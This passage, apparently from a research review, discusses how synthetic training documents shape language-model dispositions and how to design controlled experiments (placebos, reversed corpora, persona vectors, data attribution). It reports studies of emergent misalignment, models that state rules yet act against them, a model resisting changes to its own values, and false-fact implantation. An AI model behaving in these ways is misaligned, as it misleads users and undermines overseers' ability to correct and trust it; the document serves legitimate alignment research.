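The researchers also tried two kinds of positive fiction during the midtraining of filtered models. One consisted of out-of-copyright novels with a friendly AI added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, totalling 881 million tokens. The other consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Both worked much less well than the documents based on the questions, even though they made up a comparable share of midtraining. The researchers suggest that the main reason may be that those documents were more similar to the test, or that many of the stories' tokens go to plot and scenery. If similarity is the reason, general examples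 of good AI behaviour have little effect, and a developer would have to foresee the situations that matter.

On a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, positive text lowered the base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed broad traits such as openness and extraversion. The effect seems fairly narrow, which helps if the aim is to change one disposition. Post-training removed most of the differences in scores. The filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, which the study attributes to the filtered model's poor understanding of how an AI should behave. But on the misalignment questions, filtering had moved the model away from chance.

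The effect also persisted through further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models still made misaligned choices at about the same rates as right after post-training. But the effect did not protect against fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. All the models did so, regardless of what text about AI they had been trained on.

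Each corpus has only one model because a full training run cost about $35,000. The published error bars reflect eight ways of presenting the questions, not how much a second run with the same text would differ. A rise from 45% to 51% could easily be due to chance in training. The fall to 9% is much less likely to be, since the researchers trained six base models on positive documents, at three stages and on two corpora, and all six scored between 1% and 9%. The two models without synthetic text scored 31% and 45%.

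All of this evidence comes from questions with two written options, and the models were too weak for long tasks with tools. For a base model, such a question is close to asking what an AI assistant would do. A model trained on thousands of articles about AIs behaving well has learned the answer, but these questions don't test whether it would act on it.

### Documents about compassion for animals

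In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing a letter. Developers seldom train for the value it studies, so the effect of the added text is easier to separate from the effects of ordinary safety training. The study compares two ways of teaching that value to Llama 3.1 8B.

One version of the model trained on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. These documents present concern for animals as something that successful institutions practise and that helpful AI systems develop naturally. Most include made-up statistics, such as one memo's claim that a Singapore park cut the displacement of urban foxes by 65%. The other version trained on a similar number of short exchanges in which a user asks about an animal and an assistant replies with compassion.

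The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions. In one, a farmer asks for a schedule for spraying 1,200 acres of corn against aphids and doesn't mention other animals. A language model marks each reply as pass or fail on every criterion that applies. For the farmer's question, the criteria are whether the reply mentions the effects on animals, offers less harmful alternatives and gives the farmer usable advice. The table shows the scores of both versions before and after further training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

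| Unrelated training samples | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on exchanges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The gap in the first row can't show that the document form itself made the difference, because the document version learned from 27 times as much text. It trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, compared with 0.19 million for the exchange version, which learned only from the assistant's replies, averaging 74 tokens each. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this in their limitations. Many of the exchanges also began with a leading question, such as whether farmers treat yaks brutally, but when the researchers reworded these neutrally, documents still led by 7 points.

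The judge may also have favoured the document version, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh haven't yet checked its marks against those of human experts. When they had three models write 1,000 documents each from the same template, training on Gemini's produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. They suggest that Gemini writes better text for teaching values, but a judge that gives higher marks to answers in its own style would produce the same ranking.

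Competence clearly contributes to ANIMA scores. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.2%, and training on ordinary instructions, with little or nothing about animals, raised this to between 17% and 20%. In the table, the version trained on exchanges gained 10 points as the number of unrelated samples rose from 2,500 to 5,000. A model that has learned to give organised, relevant replies meets more of the criteria, including the one for usable advice. A developer who added well-written instruction data might therefore see ANIMA scores rise and attribute the gain to compassion.

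### A control on another subject

The study's best comparison removes much of this problem. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another copy of the model on documents about urban density, which were produced by the same process as the animal documents and, in their view, have a similar political leaning. After 5,000 unrelated samples, this model scored 44.8% on ANIMA, and a model trained in the same way on animal documents scored 55.7%. The two sets of documents were similar in amount and style, so the 11-point difference probably comes from their subject. The urban-density model was better at giving usable advice, which suggests that the animal documents hadn't made their model more capable overall.

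After 5,000 samples, the table shows no remaining advantage for documents over exchanges, but both versions scored about 7 points above the urban-density model. The effect of the training text's content may well have lasted even though the difference between the two forms didn't. The two document-trained models had very similar training but scored 52.2% and 55.7%, so differences of a few points between runs mean little. The paper's standard error of about 0.3 points comes from asking the same 26 questions 30 times, so it doesn't include variation from using other questions or repeating the training.

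Compassion for people seemed to improve too. The animal documents never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them scored higher than the urban-density model on questions such as how to respond to a homeless person outside an office (p = 0.007, and 0.009 after further training). The evidence is weak because there were only a few such questions and both models often produced gibberish or switched to other languages. The higher score could partly reflect more coherent answers, although Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that malformed replies were equally common in both models.

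Other spillover is harder to judge. The model trained on animal documents deferred less to users and was more reluctant to accept changes to its own values, including one that would have made it more compassionate but less capable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think this may mean the model is less open to correction. But a standard test of that trait showed no change (36.5% before and 36.7% after), and neither did tests of power-seeking and resistance to jailbreaks.

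The claim that general capability was unaffected rests on one test, HellaSwag, on which the original model scored 77% and the trained model 79%. The paper gives each score a margin of 4.2 points and labels it a 95% interval. But its p-value of 0.73 fits only if 4.2 points is the standard error, which is also about what a test of 100 questions would produce. In that case, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 14. The urban-density control is stronger evidence against a competence effect than this test.

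The study also found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants worked better than an equal number of documents about animal welfare that never mention AI. That fits the idea behind *Alignment Pretraining* that a model picks up its conduct partly from descriptions of systems like itself. The two studies differ on how well such effects last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training as a possible reason, since they often added their documents after a model had learned to follow instructions, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* added its documents before that stage. They also used a few million tokens of documents, compared with hundreds of millions or more in *Alignment Pretraining*.

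### Documents about a model's intended values

AI companies write long descriptions of how their models should behave, often called a model spec or a constitution. In 2026 several groups tested whether to train a model on text about such a description before training it on examples of the conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) generated documents that discuss a spec and trained models on them after pretraining but before the usual training on good replies. The documents included internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's news article *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. They are meant to explain why the model should behave as the later examples show.

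The researchers found that two models given identical examples of good replies could adopt different values, depending on which spec they had read about. If the documents for both specs are alike in amount and quality, any general gain in competence should be the same for both models, so it can't explain why their values differ. They also report that the method substantially reduced harmful actions in agent tasks.

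*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such results hold, using models with up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. The experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out work fairly and never mentions cost, or it can pick the cheapest crew. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, some on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control group on the same amount of unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 sample decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice of crew, so the samples don't show which motive is right.

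In new cases where the two motives conflicted, a large model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The world is fictional, so the models can't have learned these motives in pretraining, but a general leaning towards profit or fairness could still have affected their choices.

The effect was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 (2%) of the sample decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation, this model still gave the charter's rules correctly and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as the model trained without the 164 decisions. It had kept its knowledge of the charter but lost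 its disposition to follow it, as with the invented bookkeeper that backdated an invoice. A developer who tested the model only by asking about its values would have missed the change.

The researchers also tested whether documents can teach a rule that the samples never demonstrate. The charter has seven clauses, and the sample decisions illustrated only five of them. All the models learned those five, including the ones that had read unrelated text, so they were capable of applying rules of this kind. On the other two clauses, reading about the charter raised the share of correct decisions from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with an equal amount of description, so some of the learning came from the examples rather than the explanation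 around them.

Baines and colleagues used a fairly simple task, with one training run in most conditions, and they expect large companies to have better methods than the public ones the study copied. The other work from 2026 that they summarise also had mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 post by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that documents about Claude's constitution improved conduct in agent tasks unlike those in training. The improvement could last through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when a model was trained to reason at length, and they saw no clear improvement in realistic conversations or agent tasks. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but the benefits were weaker when the model had to resist pressure.

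The effect weakened similarly when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of sample decisions. With sample decisions, documents about the charter raised a smaller model's rate of following it by 34 points over the control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was 8 points. When a version of the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it had seen only in the documents, used them to narrow down the crews, and then picked the cheapest one anyway.

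## How to isolate a targeted effect

Take the developer whose model rose from 64% to 70% on ETHICS after training on two billion words of advice columns, court judgments and essays on right and wrong. Comparing the model before and after is a poor way to find what caused the gain, because several things changed at once. The later model had more training, on text that was better written than the average web page, often ended in a verdict, and was all about morals. A good experiment adds comparison models that share some of these differences but not others.

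### Placebo and reversed text

A placebo corpus matches the treatment text in amount, style and quality but leaves out the moral content. It could be two billion words of gardening columns, judgments about shipping contracts and essays on engineering, with as many verdicts and equally long sentences. If the treatment text raises a model's ETHICS score by six points and the placebo raises it by four, then longer training and careful prose explain about four of the six points. The placebo for a filter is removing an equal amount of other text of similar quality.

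Control text is harder to match in style than in amount. The control models of Baines and colleagues were trained on as many tokens as the others, but those tokens came from a general corpus, which differs greatly in style from thousands of synthetic documents about one invented world. The urban-density documents of Brazilek and Tidmarsh were closer to a placebo because they came from the same process as the treatment documents. Fine-tuning studies can match the two sets of text even more closely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared models trained on programs with security holes to models trained on secure ones, and counted only the difference between them as an effect of the insecure content.

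OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the study by Korbak and colleagues mentioned earlier, is harder to interpret because it had no placebo. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. On tests in conversation, both document-trained copies scored at least as well as the third. The researchers suggest that the documents made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. But both copies also had 340 million more tokens of training than the third, which could explain the scores instead. A fourth copy trained on 230,000 documents about, say, hospital managers would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

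The text about badly behaved AIs is an example of a reversed-content arm, a version of the corpus with the same situations but the opposite conduct. It rules out another explanation, that the model merely learned about the subject. A model trained on thousands of stories in which bookkeepers falsify invoices learns as much about invoices as one trained on stories about honest bookkeepers. If the two models then behave differently, the cause must be what the bookkeepers did. The reversed arm can't replace the placebo, though. If the model trained on honest stories is honest in 70% of tasks and the other in 50%, only a placebo shows whether the honest stories raised honesty or the dishonest ones lowered it.

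### Equal tokens and equal capability

Two models trained on the same number of tokens can still differ in capability. Suppose the treated model finishes with 62% on a story comprehension test and the placebo model with 59%. If the developer saved checkpoints during training, they can also compare the behavior of the placebo model and the treated checkpoint that scored 59%. A difference in behavior that appears both at equal tokens and at equal comprehension is unlikely to come from better comprehension.

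The capability test should resemble the skill that the ethics test needs. The OpenAI researchers found no significant difference between their three models on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming. That is reassuring, but those tests would hardly reveal a difference in the ability to follow a story. A checkpoint that scores exactly 59% may also have been lucky on those questions, so it is safer to choose the checkpoint using half of the capability test and confirm the match on the other half. For a claim about recognising wrongdoing, matching on capability would remove too much of the effect, so the equal-token comparison is more relevant.

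### Runs, doses and later tests

A difference between a single pair of models could be due to chance in training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model twice, with different random seeds. On a ten-point alignment scale, the insecure version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.99 points worse than the secure one with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other. Only the 2.06-point gap was statistically significant.

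Testing several doses makes a chance result easier to recognise. The developer keeps the total amount of added text constant and replaces a quarter, half or all of the placebo with treatment text. If the moral content has an effect, the model's conduct should shift in the same direction at each step, or level off. Baines and colleagues varied both the amount of document text, from a million to a billion tokens, and the mix of sample decisions that followed. Changing the mix moved the models' choices more than even large changes in the amount of document text, which a study with a single dose could not have found.

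Tests on new topics guard against documents that resemble the questions. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the documents writes the test. A second experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how much testing on new topics can matter. They invented "Python 4", a programming language with odd rules such as a double semicolon at the end of each line, and trained models on documents describing all the rules. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that showed only four of the eight rules they tested. After fine-tuning, the models wrote more correct programs overall, but models of every size followed the other four rules less often. From the overall score alone, it would have seemed that the documents and the examples worked well together.

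Changing the test format rules out practice with one kind of question as the explanation for a result. In the OpenAI study, the three models ranked in the expected order on two-option questions, with a smaller gap on questions less closely related to the documents. The gap mostly disappeared in conversation and on tasks with tools. Two of the conversation tests still separated the document-trained models, but the model trained on documents about good AIs did better on one, a blackmail scenario, and worse on the other, a set of difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being.

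Researchers need to repeat all of this after giving every version the same ordinary post-training, since people will use the post-trained model. OpenAI's models had been trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning but had received no safety training, so the result provides little evidence about how the documents would combine with a developer's usual safety data.

### Paired outcomes

A change in conduct can come from new knowledge or from a new disposition, and measuring both on the same scenarios helps to tell them apart. Take the model that backdates an invoice. The developer first asks it whether backdating is wrong, then, in a separate session, gives it the books and a sales target. He does this for hundreds of scenarios before adding any text, and keeps those that the model labels correctly, because there it has little left to learn about which answer people approve of. If the model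 falsifies the books in fewer of these scenarios after training on the treatment text, but not after training on the placebo, a change in disposition is the better explanation. He chooses the scenarios by the labels given before training because choosing by later labels could leave each model with a different set.

A test can also vary the cost of behaving well. Baines and colleagues set how much more the charter's choice of crew cost than the cheapest crew. When the sample decisions didn't favour either motive, models that had read about the charter kept following it as the price difference grew. After the 2% of conflicting samples, their adherence fell sharply as the difference grew. A test at a single small price difference could have missed much of that change.

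For bias, the natural pair is the stereotyped share of errors on ambiguous BBQ items and accuracy on the disambiguated ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has five small models, pretrained with different random seeds. She makes two copies of each and trains one on moral essays and the other on a placebo. She then measures how often each copy gets moral labels right, and how often it stays honest in bookkeeping tasks where a false entry would let it meet its target. The table gives the change in percentage points from the starting model. All numbers are invented.

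| Starting model | Labels, essays | Labels, placebo | Difference | Honesty, essays | Honesty, placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 | −0.5 | 9 | −2 | 11 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Mean | 6.1 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 13 | 1 | 12 |

Each entry in a difference column is a difference between differences:

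dᵢ = (essaysᵢ − startᵢ) − (placeboᵢ − startᵢ).

The starting score cancels out, but it is still worth measuring because it shows that the placebo raised the label score almost as much as the essays did. Without a placebo, a developer would have attributed the whole 6.1-point gain to the essays.

With n models and a standard deviation s among the differences, the 95% interval is

mean ± t · s / √n,

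where t is 2.78 for five models. For honesty, s is 2.0 and the interval runs from 9.5 to 14.5 points. For labels, s is 0.76 and the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.6, so the essays may have taught the model nothing about moral labels that the placebo didn't. The essays clearly changed its conduct, at least in bookkeeping.

Pairing the copies helps a lot because some starting models respond more than others to any extra text, and the subtraction removes much of that variation. If she had ignored which copies belonged together, the standard error for honesty would have been 1.6 instead of 0.9. The number of models matters even more, partly because t rises quickly as the sample shrinks. With the same s, the margin would be 5 points on either side with three models and 18 with two, so an experiment with two runs per version could easily miss an effect of 12 points.

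### Choosing corpora by their gain on a test

A developer might run a quick test on many corpora, rather than a thorough test on one, and keep whichever raises the ETHICS score most. This search would probably tend to favor text that improves general capability. That is an inference from the correlations across models and from the fact that a score combines capability, disposition and familiarity. No one seems to have published an experiment that selects corpora by an ethics score and then measures what else they change.

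The reasoning depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose there are 20, and the part of their ETHICS gain that comes from capability has a standard deviation of 3 points, while the parts from disposition and chance each have a standard deviation of 1 point. If these parts are independent and normally distributed, the total gains have a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1) = 3.3 points, and the best of 20 will on average beat the mean by 1.87 times that, or 6.2 points. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, so about 5.1 points come from capability and about 0.6 each from disposition and chance.

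Now suppose the 20 candidates are versions of the same stories with different endings, so the capability part varies by only half a point. The winner's advantage shrinks to 2.8 points, but 1.2 of those points come from disposition, twice as much as before. A developer who wants to change conduct should therefore compare candidates of similar quality and accept smaller gains. Better still, she could rank them by their effect on conduct, relative to a placebo.

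### Spillover and emergent misalignment

Training text can also change dispositions it never mentions. A placebo won't reveal this spillover, because the content itself causes it, so the developer needs to test those dispositions too.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it did so about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how broad the change was.

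Betley and colleagues had good controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching mostly didn't either, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which training on the teaching version also raised misalignment above the original model's level.

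*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three runs per dataset. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. In a separate test, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. This suggests that the damage can be repaired, but also that measuring a model only after post-training may hide how much a corpus changed it.

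Later work suggests that how often the effect appears depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it with both seeds in only two of twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which have well over 200 billion parameters. It also appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned over 90% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its answers were not yet significantly worse than those of the secure-code version. Comparing the models at equal skill on the task, instead of at the end of training, would therefore change the conclusion about whether this training data causes misalignment.

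Training text doesn't have to be harmful to make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, in five grades from slightly wrong to absurd. They used models trained on correct answers as controls. When the training questions were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. General knowledge scores held up well, apart from a modest loss with some of the trivia data. The models trained on wrong answers also wrote wrong answers, but in multiple-choice questions they still assigned more probability to the right ones. This looks much like having moral knowledge without acting on it.

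Absurd answers might have taught the model to play a fool or a liar, so the researchers also compared two sets of answers that asserted the same falsehoods, about twelve recent facts. For one set, they told a model to assert the false version of each fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The second set caused less misalignment on eleven of the twelve facts. Across facts, misalignment was also higher where the model's internal activations still favoured the truth after training (r = 0.96 for the first set). The researchers conclude that asserting what it doesn't believe misaligns the model. However, they tested only twelve facts, and the two sets also differ in wording, so other causes are possible.

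The finding is a reason to be wary of curation edits that make text false, such as swapping "he" and "she" in a history book. Nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining; Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on questions and answers.

Spillover can be welcome. OpenAI reports that training models to behave beneficially in a single field improved their alignment in unrelated ones.

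### Persona vectors

Testing every disposition through conversations is slow, and a tester may not think of the one that changed. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait from the model's internal activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. The researcher prompts the model to show a trait such as sycophancy, then prompts it to show the opposite. A second model scores the replies, and the researcher keeps only coherent ones that clearly fit. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the average activations at one layer for the two kinds of reply, the persona vector is

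v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

To see how training changed the model, the researcher gives it neutral questions before and after and computes the shift along this direction:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / ‖v‖.

A positive shift means the activations moved towards the trait. Chen and colleagues found that this shift correlated strongly with how much the trait showed in the model's answers. They also proposed running training data through the model before fine-tuning, to flag datasets whose text produces activations far along an unwanted direction.

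Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract usable directions after only 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Adding these early directions to the activations of the finished assistant still made it more evil or more sycophantic. But the directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. So for an experiment on added text, it makes sense to extract the direction from the checkpoint that all versions of the model share and apply it to each version.

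The measurement is also small enough to repeat throughout training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs only 115 neutral prompts per checkpoint. It measures the activations before the model writes anything, so the style of the answers has less influence on the result.

The method has a clear limit as a forecast of misalignment. In the graded datasets of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, answers that were more wrong lay further along the directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, so the method would have given a sensible warning. But it couldn't distinguish the two sets of false answers about the same fact, even though one misaligned the model more. The vectors detected falsehood, which predicts misalignment only when the two rise together. Filters that read the text did worse. A safety classifier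 flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false-fact datasets, compared with at least 76% of openly harmful medical or financial advice.

Some of the information needed for a forecast may not be in the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. Persona vectors are therefore best used alongside tests of the model's behavior, as an extra outcome that may reveal unexpected changes.

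### Training-data attribution

Attribution methods start from a trained model and estimate which documents contributed to a given behaviour. If f is a score and θ stands for the model's parameters, then the influence of a document z can mean the change in the score from training without it,

f(θ₋z) − f(θ),

or the rate at which the score changes as the document gets slightly more weight. Retraining without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers approximate these quantities, often from the gradients that training uses. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that an estimate for one kind of change doesn't carry over to another. A document that taught a model something early on may be useless to it later, so the most influential documents of the past aren't necessarily the ones to add.

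Coalson and colleagues traced the toxicity of a model with 160 million parameters to its training text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest estimated influence on toxicity cut it by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. Whole documents were too coarse a unit because their scores reflected common words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. The researchers then subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training. This reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten and kept the model's fluency within normal bounds.

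That subtraction might also help with ethics scores. If f is the ETHICS score, attribution will probably rank generally instructive documents highly, for the same reason that a search over whole corpora would. Subtracting each document's influence on capability tests might leave the documents that matter for moral judgement in particular, though this too is untested.

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should lead to reusable rules, such as a kind of passage worth adding, and that developers should test whether each rule works on new data and beats simpler ways of selecting text, such as perplexity or a quality classifier, at equal total compute. That total includes the compute used to find the rule, so if attribution uses a fifth of the budget, the simpler method gets the same amount for more training text or more trial mixtures. They write that their position fails if attribution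 can't win under these terms. The toxicity result hasn't passed this test, because the trials on larger models reused the same text and nobody counted the compute used in the method's search.

They report no experiments of their own, but the demand for equal resources is still sound for ethics and bias, because a developer could easily spend months tracing influences and end up with a rule no better than "add well-edited text about people".

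### What the design costs

A full experiment requires many training runs, and the compute they take depends largely on the stage at which the text is added. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training each base model on about 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The table scales that figure by the number of tokens, so the lower rows are rough estimates. The last column assumes five runs each for a treatment, a placebo and a reversed corpus.

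| When the model reads the added text | Tokens per run | Chip-hours per run | Chip-hours for 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 20,000 | 300,000 |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 1,800 | 27,000 |
| After midtraining | 1 billion | 36 | 550 |

Fifteen midtraining runs take little more compute than one complete run. When text is added late, training on it takes almost no compute, and post-training takes more. The instruction stage in *Alignment Pretraining* covered about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 145 chip-hours per model by the same scaling. Testing three doses of each corpus would mean training and post-training 45 models, which would take about 8,000 chip-hours before preference training and testing. That is less than half the compute needed to train a single model from scratch.

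Writing the documents needn't take many resources either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that implanting a false fact in a model typically took 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Changing a disposition may well take more. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), persona vectors add about 13 chip-hours per trait if the researcher searches thoroughly for the best layer and strength, and that search is needed only once per starting model.

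Late runs usually start from one pretrained model, so the spread among them doesn't show how a differently pretrained model would respond to the same text. A developer can check this with little compute by starting from several small models, as in the worked example. Late runs also can test only text that a developer adds. To find out what a filter on the pretraining corpus does, the developer has to pretrain again without the filtered text, and once more for the placebo.
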